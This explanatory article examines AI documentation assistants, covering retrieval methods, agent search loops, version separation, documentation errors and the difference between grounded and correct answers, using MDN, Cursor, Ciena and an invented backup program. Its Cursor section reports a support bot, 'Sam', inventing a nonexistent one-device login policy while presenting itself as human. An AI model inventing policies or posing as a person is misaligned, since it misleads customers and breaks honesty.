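# Question-answering agents over software documentation: grounding, correctness and accuracy guarantees

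## What a documentation assistant is and how it can mislead

A documentation assistant is an AI agent that answers users' questions about a program from that program's user guide. The user types a question in ordinary words, such as how long the program keeps old backups, and gets a short written answer, often with links to the pages it is based on. Companies put these assistants on their documentation sites, inside their programs and on their support email addresses. Their users include beginners who don't yet know the name of what they need and administrators who know which setting they want but don't want to read several pages to find it.

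Discourse, which makes forum software, runs an assistant named Ask Discourse. It searches a forum's settings, the documentation and the discussions on the company's own support forum, and writes an answer from what it finds. One user who commented on the announcement found the answers clear and confident, and added, "I'm not sure how I might tell if it gave me bad information." This problem is general because people who could easily recognise a wrong answer would often not need to ask.

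### Answering from memory and answering from a guide

A documentation assistant writes its answers with a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Given a question, the model can produce a plausible answer. It retains a good deal of information about software from its training, and people loosely call this information its memory. Users cannot trace an answer from this memory to its source, and the memory includes nothing from after the training text's cutoff date.

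*What model choice for Cursor support?*, a thread on the forum of the AI code editor Cursor, gives a small example. A user had asked the model Grok how to zoom with the mouse wheel, and Grok's answer left out the option in Cursor's settings that does this. The reply on the forum attributed the omission to the model's cutoff date. The cutoff may be part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it, because the user got an accurate answer by letting Cursor choose the model automatically, and the models it chooses from have cutoff dates too. Grok's training text may never have mentioned the option, or the model may have failed to produce it, and nobody can tell which from the answer alone.

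A model that lacks a piece of information often answers anyway, in the same even tone it uses when it has the information. This is usually called hallucination, which *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* (Fisher, 2025) explains as confidently generating false information instead of acknowledging uncertainty.

A documentation assistant adds a search step before the model writes its answer. Software finds the passages in the guide that are relevant to the question and gives them to the model along with the question. This search is called retrieval. A passage, which engineers often call a "chunk", is a piece of the guide, such as a paragraph or a section.

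The guide is a fixed set of documents written for a particular version of the program, so a reader can check an answer against it. The reader can break the answer into claims, which are single statements that can be checked separately, and look for each one in the guide. When the guide doesn't answer a question, the assistant can decline and tell the user that the guide doesn't cover it. A model answering from memory has no comparably clear boundary between what it covers and what it doesn't.

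Even when an assistant retrieves passages from the documentation, its model can still fill a gap in the guide with something it learned in training or made up. This added material reads just like the material taken from the guide. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that supplying AI products with relevant documents has made their answers more accurate but not fully accurate, and that the way people use these products still encourages them to assume a polished answer is correct.

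### Mozilla's two helpers

MDN is a large reference work for web developers, run by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Readers often complained that MDN was excellent for people who knew what to look for but difficult for everyone else. In January 2023 the MDN team started experimenting with GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, and at the end of June it launched two features built on the model. People have confused the two features ever since, but they worked quite differently.

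AI Help was a documentation assistant in the sense used above. According to MDN's *Introducing AI Help (Beta)*, it searched for the sections of MDN closest in meaning to the user's question, passed them to the model, and showed links to the articles it had used. Only readers with an account could use it. The announcement, as revised on July 8, warned that some answers "can be incomplete or wrong" and urged readers to check the linked articles.

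AI Explain was a button on MDN's code examples that any visitor could press. It sent the code to GPT-3.5, which wrote an explanation without being given any MDN text. The explanation was therefore based on the code and what the model had learned in training, even though the button was on a documentation page.

MDN's postmortem, *Reflections on AI Explain*, describes how the team had tested the feature. They generated explanations for all 25,820 unique code examples on the site and had GPT-4, a stronger model, sort them into accurate, somewhat inaccurate and incorrect. Staff then read a random sample of those not rated accurate, and checked by hand some common programming concepts and some cases they expected to be hard. The weakness of this method is that, outside the hand-picked set, nobody rechecked the explanations GPT-4 had passed, so they would have missed any it passed wrongly. The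 postmortem doesn't report how many explanations fell into each group, only the conclusion that the explanations were helpful often enough to justify a beta.

The team based that conclusion on the view that people learn by trying out incorrect ideas and discarding them, and that even a wrong answer from a peer can get a beginner unstuck. They therefore aimed for AI Explain to be helpful and did not expect it to match the precision of the reference pages. The argument has some merit, but it depends on the learner finding out that the answer was wrong, and MDN is where a web developer would normally check.

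AI Explain was live for 65 hours, during which 24,132 visitors generated 44,229 explanations. On the evening of June 30, a community member opened a complaint on GitHub, the site where MDN develops its code in public. The complaint, which TechSpot quotes, described answers that "may be correct by happenstance" and received 1,287 upvotes. TechSpot blames AI Help, but the complaint was about AI Explain. MDN disabled AI Explain the next morning.

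The team found eleven distinct examples of inaccurate or misleading output that people had shared. Four involved web features too new for GPT-3.5, whose training text ended in 2021. Three involved code that many developers would struggle to explain, and two other explanations overlooked details of syntax. Another was mostly right but reported that a closing tag was missing when it was there. The last example did not include the text of the response, so the team could not analyse it. Mozilla's *Responsibly empowering developers with AI on MDN*, a statement from the week after launch, adds an example that combined a true claim and a false one in the same sentence. The explanation described a grid with two rows and two columns, but the code defined only the two rows.

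The published numbers do not show how often AI Explain was wrong. Readers voted on 3.34% of the explanations, or roughly 1,480 votes, and 68.9% of those votes were "helpful", slightly below the 70 to 75% that MDN usually sees for its features. These votes measure whether readers felt helped, and a beginner who is wrongly told that a grid has two columns has little reason to object. The eleven examples don't establish an error rate either, because they are only the ones people happened to notice and post.

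The postmortem concluded that MDN should have limited the feature to logged-in users, marked it clearly as experimental, and given the model relevant MDN content, as it did for AI Help. It also concluded that MDN should have tested the model it deployed. OpenAI had changed the default version of GPT-3.5 just before the launch, and most of the testing had used the older version. The team traced four of the eleven bad examples to this change.

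Supplying MDN content would probably have helped with the newer web features, since MDN documents them. It is less clear that it would have helped with the closing tag, because the model was given the code containing the tag and still explained it incorrectly. A model can misread a passage from a guide in the same way, and Mozilla has acknowledged incorrect answers from both tools, including AI Help.

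MDN said it would not bring AI Explain back during 2023 but hoped to resume work on it in 2024. It is unclear whether the feature ever returned. MDN kept AI Help and added a link to every answer for reporting errors. A later help page, MDN's *AI Help*, describes a version that runs on GPT-4o models. Unlike the earlier version, it draws on outside knowledge when MDN does not cover a web development question, and marks that material as coming from elsewhere. Users get more answers, but they have no MDN page to check the marked parts against.

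### The login policy that did not exist

In April 2025 some Cursor users noticed that the editor logged them out whenever they switched computers. One of them wrote to customer support and received an email signed "Sam". Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* that the email described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Fisher also quotes the email as saying that Cursor was meant to work with "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

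Cursor had no such policy, and Sam was an AI bot. The bot sent the false information to several customers, according to The Star's *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report. The user posted the exchange on Reddit, where other people said they were cancelling their subscriptions. About three hours later, a Cursor representative replied that customers could use the editor on several machines. The representative said the company had recently changed how it secured login sessions and was looking into whether that had caused the problem. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, criticised Cursor for not telling users that Sam was a bot.

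The invented one-device rule was believable to users whose editor logged them out whenever they changed machines, because it explained what they had just seen. If the email had named a menu item that did not exist, they would have discovered the mistake within a minute. They had no such way to test a made-up policy, and it gave them a reason to cancel.

It is not publicly known whether Sam had any documentation to answer from. Goldman and Fisher do not describe what material it had, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* lists even the developer of the underlying model as unknown. If Sam had no documents, the case resembles AI Explain, where a model answered from memory under a company's name. If it did have them, they quite likely could not answer the question, since Cursor's own staff were still trying to work out the cause. Sam should then have said that the documentation did not explain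 the logouts and handed the user over to a person. Either way, the case is good evidence that a support bot can invent a policy, but it does little to show how much a guide helps.

Later descriptions of Cursor's support do not fill the gap. *How technical support at Cursor uses Cursor*, an undated company post by Fisher and Hudson, describes tools that search the company's code, documentation and past conversations, but these serve human support engineers, who review each reply before sending it. Customers in *How to get a human reply*, a thread on Cursor's forum, complain that even when they ask for a person, the support address only sends replies from "Cursor's AI Support Assistant", a name that makes clear a machine is writing.

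### Tern, an invented program

An invented program is easier to reason about than a real one, because an outsider can rarely see a real program's true behaviour side by side with the question and the documents. Tern is an imaginary program that backs up and restores a user's files. The current release is 5.2, but its makers have not updated their published guide to version 5 since an earlier release.

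| | Version 5 guide | Tern 5.2 itself |
|---|---|---|
| How long Tern keeps a backup | 30 days | 30 days |
| Longest period an administrator can set | 90 days | 60 days |
| What restoring does to current files | Replaces them (on the restore page) | Replaces them |
| Encryption of backups | No mention | Tern encrypts them |

The second row has a mismatch because release 5.2 lowered the maximum from 90 days to 60 and nobody updated the guide. An older guide, for version 4, lists a backup retention period of 14 days.

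Suppose a user of Tern 5.2 asks how long the program keeps backups. The answer is 30 days. If the assistant still searches the version 4 guide, it may retrieve the old page and answer "14 days", with a link to an official document that does give that figure.

An administrator asks whether Tern can keep backups for 90 days. The assistant finds the right page of the right guide, reports it accurately and answers yes. But the guide is wrong, and Tern can keep backups for only 60 days. Checking the answer against the guide will not expose the error, so the administrator may go on to promise a client 90 days.

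Another user has spent the morning working on a report and wants to look at yesterday's version. The assistant gives accurate steps for restoring a file but doesn't mention that restoring replaces the current file. The user follows the steps and loses the morning's work.

Suppose a user asks whether Tern encrypts its backups, but the guide doesn't cover encryption. A model trained on plenty of text about backup software may well answer yes, which happens to be true, and may add that only the user holds the key. The user can't tell that the first claim is a lucky guess and the second is made up.

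## How the agent finds passages and writes an answer

An administrator who runs Tern 5.2 asks, "Can Tern keep backups for 90 days?" The version 5 guide has a table of settings on its backup retention page. The row for the backup retention period lists 30 days under "Default" and 90 days under "Maximum". The assistant has to find this row among hundreds of pages and use it to write a one-sentence answer.

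In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from retrieved passages. The simplest systems run the same steps in the same order for every question. In an agent loop, the model chooses what to search for and can search again after reading the results. If the documentation is short enough, developers can skip the search and give the model all of it.

### Preparing the guide

Guides are usually web pages or PDF files, so the software first converts them to plain text. It removes menus, footers and copyright lines, because a search for a word in the footer would otherwise match every page.

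Tables are harder to convert. *Beyond Top-K* (Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika, 2026) examined a 780-page financial report from the Indian state of Gujarat after conversion from PDF. In one table, the converter had moved the decimal point of 11.00 per cent into the cell below, leaving the text "1100". Even if a search finds that line and the model copies it exactly, the answer will be wrong by a factor of 100. No search method can repair errors of this size, though they affected only 0.09% of the rows with numbers.

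Next, the software splits the text into passages. A short passage can match a question more precisely than a long one, but it may lack the context needed to understand it. If the split falls just below the headings of Tern's table, the passage that follows contains "30 days" and "90 days" but doesn't show which is the default and which is the maximum.

Tamang and colleagues measured how often splitting a report into passages separates figures from their units. In the report they studied, headings give the units, a median of 13 lines above the figures. The unit is either lakh (100,000 rupees) or crore (10 million rupees), so a figure without its heading is ambiguous by a factor of 100. When they split the text every 800 characters, 67.4% of the passages containing figures had no unit. They then wrote a splitter that copies the headings into each passage. With 2,000-character passages, it reduced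 the share without a unit from 18.0% to 0.3%, but 28.9% still had no year because the report gives the year once for a table that runs over many pages. Tables in user guides are mostly much shorter, so copying the headings should work better there.

### Scoring passages by their words

When the question arrives, the software gives every passage a score. The standard method for matching words is BM25, a formula from the 1990s that search engines still use. For a question *q* and a passage *p*, it adds up a contribution from each word *t* in the question:

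score(q, p) = Σ IDF(t) × [ f(t, p) × (k₁ + 1) ] / [ f(t, p) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |p| / L) ]

IDF(t) = ln( 1 + (N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5) )

Here f(t, p) is the number of times the word t occurs in the passage p, |p| is the passage's length in words, and L is the average passage length. N is the number of passages in the guide, and n(t) is the number that contain t. Developers choose the constants k₁ and b, often 1.2 and 0.75.

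Inverse document frequency (IDF) gives rare words more weight than common ones. Suppose Tern's guide has 400 passages and "backup" occurs in 240 of them, which gives it a weight of 0.51. "Days" occurs in 40 passages (weight 2.29), "keep" in 30 (2.58), and "90" in only 4 (4.49).

The rest of the formula adjusts these weights for repetition and passage length. In a passage of average length, a word that occurs once contributes its weight. A word that occurs twice contributes 1.375 times its weight, and no number of occurrences can contribute more than 2.2 times its weight, which limits how much repeating one word can raise a passage's score. The constant b penalises long passages because they contain more words of every kind. In a passage twice the average length, a single occurrence contributes 0.71 times the word's weight.

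Suppose the retention passage is of average length and contains "backup" once, "days" twice and "90" once. It scores 0.51 + 3.15 + 4.49, or about 8.2. A passage advising users to keep the computer on during backups matches "keep" and "backup" and scores about 3.1. The correct passage scores much higher, mostly because it contains "90".

If the administrator had asked about "three months" instead, the retention passage would match only "backup" and score 0.51, and the advice about keeping the computer on would rank above it. BM25 has no information about what words mean. It works well when users and writers choose the same words, which they often do for error messages and the names of settings. It works badly when a beginner describes something without knowing its name.

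### Embeddings, reranking and the prompt

An embedding model handles different wordings better. It turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding or a vector, and its makers train it to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The software computes a list E(p) for each passage in advance and a list E(q) for the question when it arrives, and then compares them by the cosine of the angle between them:

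similarity(q, p) = E(q) · E(p) / ( ‖E(q)‖ × ‖E(p)‖ )

The closer the result is to 1, the more similar the texts. "Three months" and "90 days" should have fairly similar embeddings, so this search has a good chance of finding the retention passage. But "14 days" and "90 days" also have similar embeddings. The version 4 and version 5 pages on retention differ in little more than their numbers, so an embedding search can easily rank the old page first.

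Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the results. A common way to merge them is to give each passage 1/(60 + r) points for ranking r-th on a list, then add its points from both lists. This avoids comparing BM25 scores with cosines, which are on different scales.

A reranker then reorders the best candidates. This model processes the question and a passage together, so it can detect when a passage mentions backups and 90 days but is about something else. Running it on the whole guide would be too slow. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) tested reranking on the 20 best matches for each question. On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean the relevant documents were nearer the top, reranking raised the score from 45.0 to 49.0 on questions about finance and from 46.0 to 47.0 on questions from a forum about English grammar.

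Finally, the software combines the top few passages with the question and some instructions to form the prompt, which is the text the model receives. *BM25 Wins at Scale* by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) uses a typical prompt, which tells the model to answer "using ONLY the information in the CONTEXT", meaning the passages, and to say explicitly when they don't contain enough to answer. This instruction makes the model less likely to answer from memory, but the software doesn't enforce it.

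Every step works for the administrator's question. The model receives the right row with its headings and writes, "Yes, you can set the backup retention period to as long as 90 days." The answer is wrong because Tern 5.2 allows only 60 days, and better retrieval cannot fix this error.

### Searching in a loop

In a fixed pipeline, the model has to make do with whatever passages the search returns. Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRAG*, describe a system from Microsoft that gives the model tools and lets it look for itself:

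- *Search* takes up to five versions of a query at once. For each, it returns up to ten results with a short extract, the title and the file name.
- *Find* looks for given words within one document and returns up to two matching passages for each.
- *Open* shows the document itself, up to 1,800 lines at a time, from the start or from a line the model chooses.

For the question about Tern, the model might search for "keep backups 90 days", "backup retention period" and "maximum retention" in a single call. The second query finds the retention page even if the administrator wrote "three months", because the model can generate the term a manual would probably use for the setting. If the extract cuts off the table's headings, the model can use *find* to look for "maximum", or *open* to read the whole page. It can search again if the page refers to another one.

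The loop normally stops when the model writes an answer instead of calling another tool. After 15 rounds, the software requires the model to answer with what it has. On one benchmark (a standard set of test questions), the model averaged between four and five tool calls. A fourth tool, *summarize*, is for long searches. When the conversation reaches 128,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that models process), the model must record its reasoning and choose which documents to keep, and the software deletes the rest.

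The model therefore decides when to stop, and no separate check confirms that it has read enough. It may stop at the first page that seems to answer the question. Forcing an answer after 15 rounds is even riskier, because a model that has searched that long without answering has probably not found what it needs. A documentation assistant would do better to decline to answer at that point.

An agent may also not search at all. Ferrazzi and colleagues let their agent decide whether to search, and tested it on three collections, each with 500 queries that needed a search and 500 that did not. It nearly always chose correctly on questions about finance and grammar. But on factual claims to check against Wikipedia, its recall was only 49.3%, so it skipped about half of the searches it should have made. Searching too often, which is the paper's explanation, can't be the cause, because a system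 that always searched had a recall of 100%. More likely, general factual claims resembled questions the model could answer from memory, as many questions about popular software do. Developers can prevent skipped searches by making the first search compulsory, as Wang and colleagues did in one experiment.

### Giving the model the whole guide

Some models now accept a million tokens or more, which is enough for most user guides. The developers can put the entire guide in the prompt and let the model find the relevant passage as it writes. This avoids failed searches and keeps tables together with their headings. A user who asks how to restore a file is also less likely to miss the warning that restoring replaces the current file, because the warning is always in the prompt.

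The main drawback is cost. If Tern's guide is 150,000 tokens long, the model has to process all of them for every question, while the BM25 pipeline that Wang and colleagues tested used about 5,800. Providers often charge less for text that stays the same from one request to the next, which reduces the difference in cost. Models are also less reliable at using material from the middle of a very long prompt, though this has probably improved since researchers first measured it. And if the prompt contains both the version 4 and version 5 guides, the model has to work out which of two retention periods applies.

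There is little direct evidence on how well putting all the documentation in the prompt works. Tamang and colleagues note that their financial report would fit in a million-token prompt, and they list this approach among the systems they compare, but their main results give no score for it. Suresh and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on 150 questions about company filings. It answered 94% correctly when given exactly the right pages and 92% when it had to find them with the tools. Having to search therefore reduced accuracy only slightly on that test, and putting whole filings in the prompt could not have improved it much. Including everything is probably most useful for a small guide with many cross-references.

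### Which method answers more questions correctly

The most relevant comparison for a user guide is the test that Suresh and colleagues ran on WixQA, a benchmark built on 6,221 help articles from the website builder Wix. They used 200 questions from real customers, with answers that experts wrote, and a language model graded the factuality of each answer. Two other 2026 studies compared an agent with BM25 and with embeddings, but on material less like a guide:

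- Wang and colleagues used the synthetic files of a fictional company, including wiki pages, chats, tickets and emails. Their agent listed folders, looked for exact strings and read files, without a search index. They varied the size of the collection from 1,144 documents to about 512,000.
- Tamang and colleagues used their financial report. Their agent searched for exact words, viewed the outline and read any range of lines.

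The table shows the results. For the fictional company, it uses the smallest collection because that is closest in size to a guide. The three studies scored answers differently, so the numbers can be compared only within a row.

| Material | Questions | Agent | BM25 | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wix help articles | 200 | 96 | 83 | 85 |
| Fictional company, 1,144 documents | 500 | 77.4 | 74.7 | 58.1 |
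| Financial report | 51 | 58.8 | 51.0 | 15.7 (35.3 after tuning) |

The agent scores highest in every row, but its lead over BM25 is convincing only for Wix. For the fictional company, the two scores' margins of error overlap. For the financial report, the agent did better than BM25 on 13 questions and worse on 9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Even the Wix result may overstate the benefit of the loop. The agent used GPT-5-mini to write its answers. On a further set of 200 Wix questions, it scored 94 and the embedding pipelines scored 77, but the pipelines ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which are older models. The difference in models probably explains some of that gap, and it may also explain some of the gap in the table.

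Agents also use many more tokens than a single search. Suresh and colleagues did not report token use for the Wix questions, but they did for two other benchmarks. On BRIGHT, which uses difficult questions from Stack Exchange forums, the agent averaged 52,300 tokens per question and a single search averaged 20,400. On the company filings, the averages were 114,800 and 14,700. The agent ranked the right document first for 49.6% of the BRIGHT questions, compared with 8.4% for the single search. This gap overstates the agent's advantage, because the single search used Microsoft's search engine, which trades quality for speed, and the best embedding model reached 27.8% on its own. The agent that Wang and colleagues tested used 226,000 tokens per question on the smallest collection, 39 times as many as BM25, and scored 2.7 points higher.

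The poor results for embeddings also need careful interpretation, because Wang and colleagues used a small embedding model and deliberately included 326 documents that were on the right topic but had the wrong version, date or decision. Embeddings are bad at telling such documents from the correct ones. The test is therefore not a fair measure of embeddings in general, though it is relevant to a company that keeps several versions of its guide online.

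Search also matters more as the collection grows. The file-reading agent fell behind BM25 at about 10 million tokens, and on the full collection it scored 30.7 against BM25's 50.5. Wang and colleagues then gave the same agent BM25 as its search tool and tested it on 150 of the questions. On the smallest collection it scored 90.1, against 87.1 for the file-reading agent and 81.3 for BM25 alone. On the full collection it scored 69.4, against 36.9 for the file-reading agent and 54.8 for BM25 alone. So the best design in this study was an agent loop that used ranked search. A user guide is far smaller than 10 million tokens, but a collection that also includes support tickets and forum posts may not be.

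A fourth comparison, *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026), tested search tools within agents. It compared embedding search with grep, a tool that lists the lines containing a given string or pattern, on 116 questions about long chat histories. The first experiment tried ten combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the loop. Grep scored higher with all ten when the search results went straight into the conversation. When the results went into a file that the model had to open, embedding search scored higher with five of the ten. The harness mattered about as much as the search tool. Claude Opus 4.6 with grep scored 93.1% in the team's own harness and 76.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the second experiment, on the same full histories, Claude Code with grep scored 94.0%, and embeddings narrowly beat grep in the team's own harness.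 Results that change this much between two experiments in one paper give little reason to prefer grep for searching a guide. Chat histories also favour exact matching, because the answer is often a date or a name that somebody typed.

Ferrazzi and colleagues found that agents and pipelines are good at different steps. Letting the agent rewrite queries gave a higher average ranking score than a fixed rewriting step, 55.6 against 52.8. But the gain over no rewriting came entirely from two Wikipedia collections. On finance and grammar, which are narrower and so more like a software guide, both kinds of rewriting did slightly worse than the user's own words. The agent was also poor at correcting itself. It searched again on only about 10% of the questions, and 53% of the documents it then retrieved were ones it had already found. Its only tool was search, so it couldn't open a page as Microsoft's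 agent can. It used 3.3 times as many input tokens as the pipeline and took 1.5 times as long.

For most questions about a guide, a pipeline with BM25 and a reranker is a sensible place to start, and embeddings can be added for users who don't know the right words. The loop is more useful when the answer is spread over several passages. On the smallest collection, BM25 found at least one relevant passage for 94.7% of the answerable questions, but found every relevant passage for only 56.4%. In a larger collection, on questions that required a complete answer, the file-reading agent scored 56 and BM25 scored 27. A user who gets the steps for restoring a file in Tern but not the warning has received this kind of incomplete answer. Suresh and colleagues suggest sending simple questions to a pipeline and complex ones to the agent. That would save money, but a question like "How do I restore a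 file?" can look simple when its answer is not.

### Keeping versions apart

None of these methods prevents an assistant from answering a question about Tern 5 with a page about Tern 4. Ciena, which makes networking equipment, has this problem on a large scale because its customers run several releases of the same product and the documents for each release are mostly identical. Khamsepour, Cole and colleagues built a chatbot for Ciena called QAMR, which they describe in *Question Answering for Multi-Release Systems* (2026).

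QAMR keeps a separate collection of documents for each release. A language model reads the release number from the question and converts it to the form used in the documents, so that "R17.2" becomes "Release 17.20". The software then searches only that release's collection. If the user doesn't give a number, it searches the collection for the latest release.

The model also rewrites the question in two or three ways. Suppose a user has been asking about backups in Tern 5 and adds, "How long does it keep them?" One version fills in the missing words from the conversation to give "How long does Tern 5 keep backups?" Another keeps only the important words, such as "Tern 5 keep backups", because these are more likely to match a table. If there is a release number, a third version leaves it out, because many pages never mention the release they belong to.

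QAMR splits each page in half for searching, so that a match is precise. When a half matches, the software retrieves the whole page along with 500 characters from the pages before and after it. This should keep the headings of Tern's table with its rows most of the time. The model then extracts what is relevant from each page, ranks the extracts, and writes the answer from the best three. However, if it removes everything unrelated to "How do I restore a file?" during extraction, it might remove the warning.

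Khamsepour and colleagues tested QAMR on 88 questions that Ciena's experts had written about 59 documents, averaging 531 pages each, and on 159 questions about a public set of software requirements. Average answer correctness was 88.5%, 16.5 points above a more conventional pipeline. A language model graded the answers, and its grades mostly agreed with people's. The average combines roughly 92% for Ciena's documents and 85% for the public ones. Only Ciena's documents cover several releases, so the 92% is the better measure of how QAMR handles versions.

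It is harder to tell which part of the design was responsible. The team began with a version that had none of the four extra steps, which scored 68.3% on Ciena's questions, and tried adding each step separately. Rewriting the questions, which includes finding the release number, raised the score to 72.3%, and using two sizes of passage raised it to 72.1%. Ranking the extracts lowered it to 64.4%, and extracting the relevant text lowered it to 59.3%. All four together reached about 92%, so the steps evidently work better in combination. But the team did not remove single steps from the full system, so a developer can't tell from these results which one could be dropped without lowering the score. QAMR took an average of 41 seconds to answer each of Ciena's questions on a single graphics processor.

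Most of the remaining errors came from retrieving the wrong text. One cause was that users and the documents used different terms. A question about "performance monitoring" got an accurate answer, but the same question with "PM" got a poor one because the documents never use the abbreviation. The paper recommends a glossary that translates users' terms into the guide's.

With separate collections, a Tern 5 user who names the version would no longer get "14 days" from the version 4 guide. But a Tern 4 user who doesn't name the version would get "30 days", which is wrong for them. An assistant inside the program can avoid this error by reading the version number from the program instead of relying on the user.

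### Writing a guide that software can search

Companies that build these assistants often can't change the search engine or the model, but they can change the documentation. *Optimizing and Evaluating Enterprise Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Packowski, Halilovic and colleagues, 2024) describes what a team of writers at IBM learned from changing theirs. Some of their advice may matter less with newer models.

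IBM's documentation consists of short "topics", each about one subject. The team's software searched for relevant topics and gave the model their complete text, so it didn't need to split them into passages. It also converted each table into lists by row and by column, which kept every value with its heading. This worked because the writers already had rules that kept topics short and tables simple.

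The experiments led to five guidelines: simplifying complex tables, explaining pictures in the text, adding a summary to long procedures, introducing every list with a clear sentence, and avoiding nested steps. These would also help human readers, especially those who use screen readers.

To test the effect of rewriting, the team took 189 questions about the Earth from a public benchmark. One asked for the level of carbon dioxide before the industrial era. The source gave two figures in one sentence, 180 and 280 parts per million, and the assistant chose the wrong one. A small edit to the sentence fixed this, and after similar edits the assistant answered all 189 questions correctly. This result doesn't predict how it would do on new questions, because the writers were editing the text to fix these. But it shows that an unclear sentence can cause an error that looks like the model's fault.

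A clear topic can also fail to answer what people ask. The source gives the example of a draft that explains what credentials are and why they matter, when users want to know where to find theirs. It suggests having a model generate the questions that a draft answers and comparing them with questions from real users.

The team also reviewed the answers that one live assistant gave and recorded where each failure occurred. Of the valid questions in July, 60% had a topic in the documentation, the search found the topic for 42%, and 32% got a helpful answer. Writers then filled many of the gaps, and by December 75% had a topic, but the search found it for only 40%, and helpful answers fell to 27%. The team could see that the fault was in the search only because it had recorded each stage separately. The paper doesn't explain why the search got worse. The new topics may have competed with the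 old ones, or the questions or the search engine may have changed.

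## Grounded, correct and complete answers

Better search gives the model the right passage more often. The quality of the answer then depends on whether it is grounded in the guide, correct about the program, and complete enough for the user to act on. An answer can have one of these properties without the others.

### Three definitions

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) gives a careful definition of grounding, under the name "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). To test a sentence *s* against passages *P*, an evaluator asks whether an ordinary reader would agree with the statement "According to *P*, *s*". "According to the version 5 guide, an administrator can set the backup retention period to 90 days" passes. "According to the version 5 guide, Tern encrypts its backups" fails, because the guide doesn't mention encryption.

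Many sentences in a conversation mean little by themselves. If a user asks whether Tern can keep backups for longer than 30 days and the assistant replies "Yes, up to 90", the evaluator has to restate the reply as "Tern can keep backups for up to 90 days" before testing it. Rashkin and colleagues call this restatement an explicature. The evaluator also has to fix a time *t*, because a sentence about "the latest release" can be true one month and false the next. In the full definition, a sentence *s* is AIS if it meets four conditions:

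- The system supplies the passages *P* along with *s*.
- A reader can tell what *s* means, given the conversation so far and the time *t*.
- The restatement of *s* is a statement (a question doesn't qualify) that makes sense without the conversation.
- A reader would agree, with whatever level of confidence the evaluators have chosen, that according to *P* the restated sentence holds at time *t*.

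The definition does not require *P* to be true. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately take the source as given and leave its quality to other measures.

A claim is grounded if the guide entails it, meaning that the claim must be true if the relevant passages are. An answer is grounded if all its claims are. This is slightly looser than AIS, since the assistant doesn't have to supply the passages. If a model produces "30 days" from its training without searching the guide, its claim about Tern 5 is still grounded.

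An answer is correct if it is true of the user's version of the program and answers the question asked. It is complete if it includes everything the user needs to act safely and succeed. Evaluators need to know about both the program and the user to check correctness and completeness, but they can check grounding just by comparing the answer with the documentation.

The users of Tern 5.2 show how the properties come apart:

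| Answer | Grounded in the version 5 guide | Correct | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You can keep backups for 90 days." | Yes | No, the maximum is 60 | No |
| "Yes, Tern encrypts its backups." | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accurate steps for restoring a file, with no warning that restoring replaces the current one | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Tern keeps backups for 14 days." | No, only in the version 4 guide | No, it keeps them for 30 | No |

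The last row shows that grounding depends on which documents count as the guide. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, calls an answer "grounded" only if its main claims validly cite the relevant law, and "misgrounded" if it misrepresents a source it cites or cites one that doesn't apply. An accurate summary of a ruling from the wrong jurisdiction is therefore misgrounded, though a computer scientist might call it grounded. The "14 days" answer is the same kind of mistake. The narrower computer-science sense is more convenient for a documentation assistant because it separates misreading a page from choosing the wrong one.

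### The argument from grounded to correct

It is natural to think that an answer taken faithfully from the official guide must be right. That conclusion follows if five premises are true:

1. The guide is true.
2. The passage applies to this user's version, platform and permissions.
3. The passage entails every claim in the answer.
4. The claims answer the question the user asked.
5. The answer leaves out nothing essential.

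The last premise is needed only for completeness. The others are enough for correctness, because a true passage cannot entail a false claim. If a grounded claim is false, something in the guide must be false too, at least for this user. A perfect test of grounding would show that the passage entails the claims, but it would provide no evidence for the other four premises.

### Errors in the guide

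Several studies have looked for errors in software documentation, mostly in open-source projects, where researchers can compare the documentation with the code. *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (Tan, Wagner and Treude, 2022) searched documentation for names of functions, variables and other pieces of code. It counted a name as outdated if the code contained it when somebody last edited the page but no longer does. Of 918 popular GitHub projects, 28.9% had at least one outdated name, and the names had been out of date for an average of 4.7 years. A separate analysis of the full history of 800 projects found that 82.3% had contained an outdated name at some point.

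The problem is smaller than these figures suggest. Only 3.9% of all names were outdated, and only 5.4% of Google's own projects had an outdated name. Some of the detections were false alarms. When Tan and colleagues reported suspected errors to 15 Google projects, four responded positively, four disagreed and seven had not replied by the time of writing. However, the method can only find names that have disappeared. It would miss the error in Tern's guide, since the retention setting still exists and only its maximum has changed.

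*READU* (Baek, Krampf and Pradel, 2026) describes a tool that can find more kinds of error. After each change to a project, it uses language models to compare the documentation with the code and with outside facts, such as the features of other software the project uses. The team ran it on 6,000 recent changes to six large projects, including Linux, and checked the alerts by hand. The tool found 244 errors that the changes had introduced, or about one for every 25 changes, and 75% of its alerts were correct. The team reported 66 of the errors, and developers have so far confirmed 44 and fixed 26. One error was in a Linux how-to page, which still gave the old name of a field after a developer had renamed it.

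The true number of errors is probably higher. Baek and colleagues did not measure how many the tool missed, and they left out errors that existed before the change. For example, the documentation of AutoGPT allowed version 16.10 of Node.js when the project needed version 22, but the tool discarded this alert because the mismatch predated the change.

*CASCADE* (2026) describes a text-matching function whose documentation implied that it ignored capitalization, so that "HELLO World!" would count as starting with "hell". The function is actually case-sensitive, and the developers later corrected the documentation by changing one word. An assistant that relied on the original documentation would have given a fluent, grounded answer that was false.

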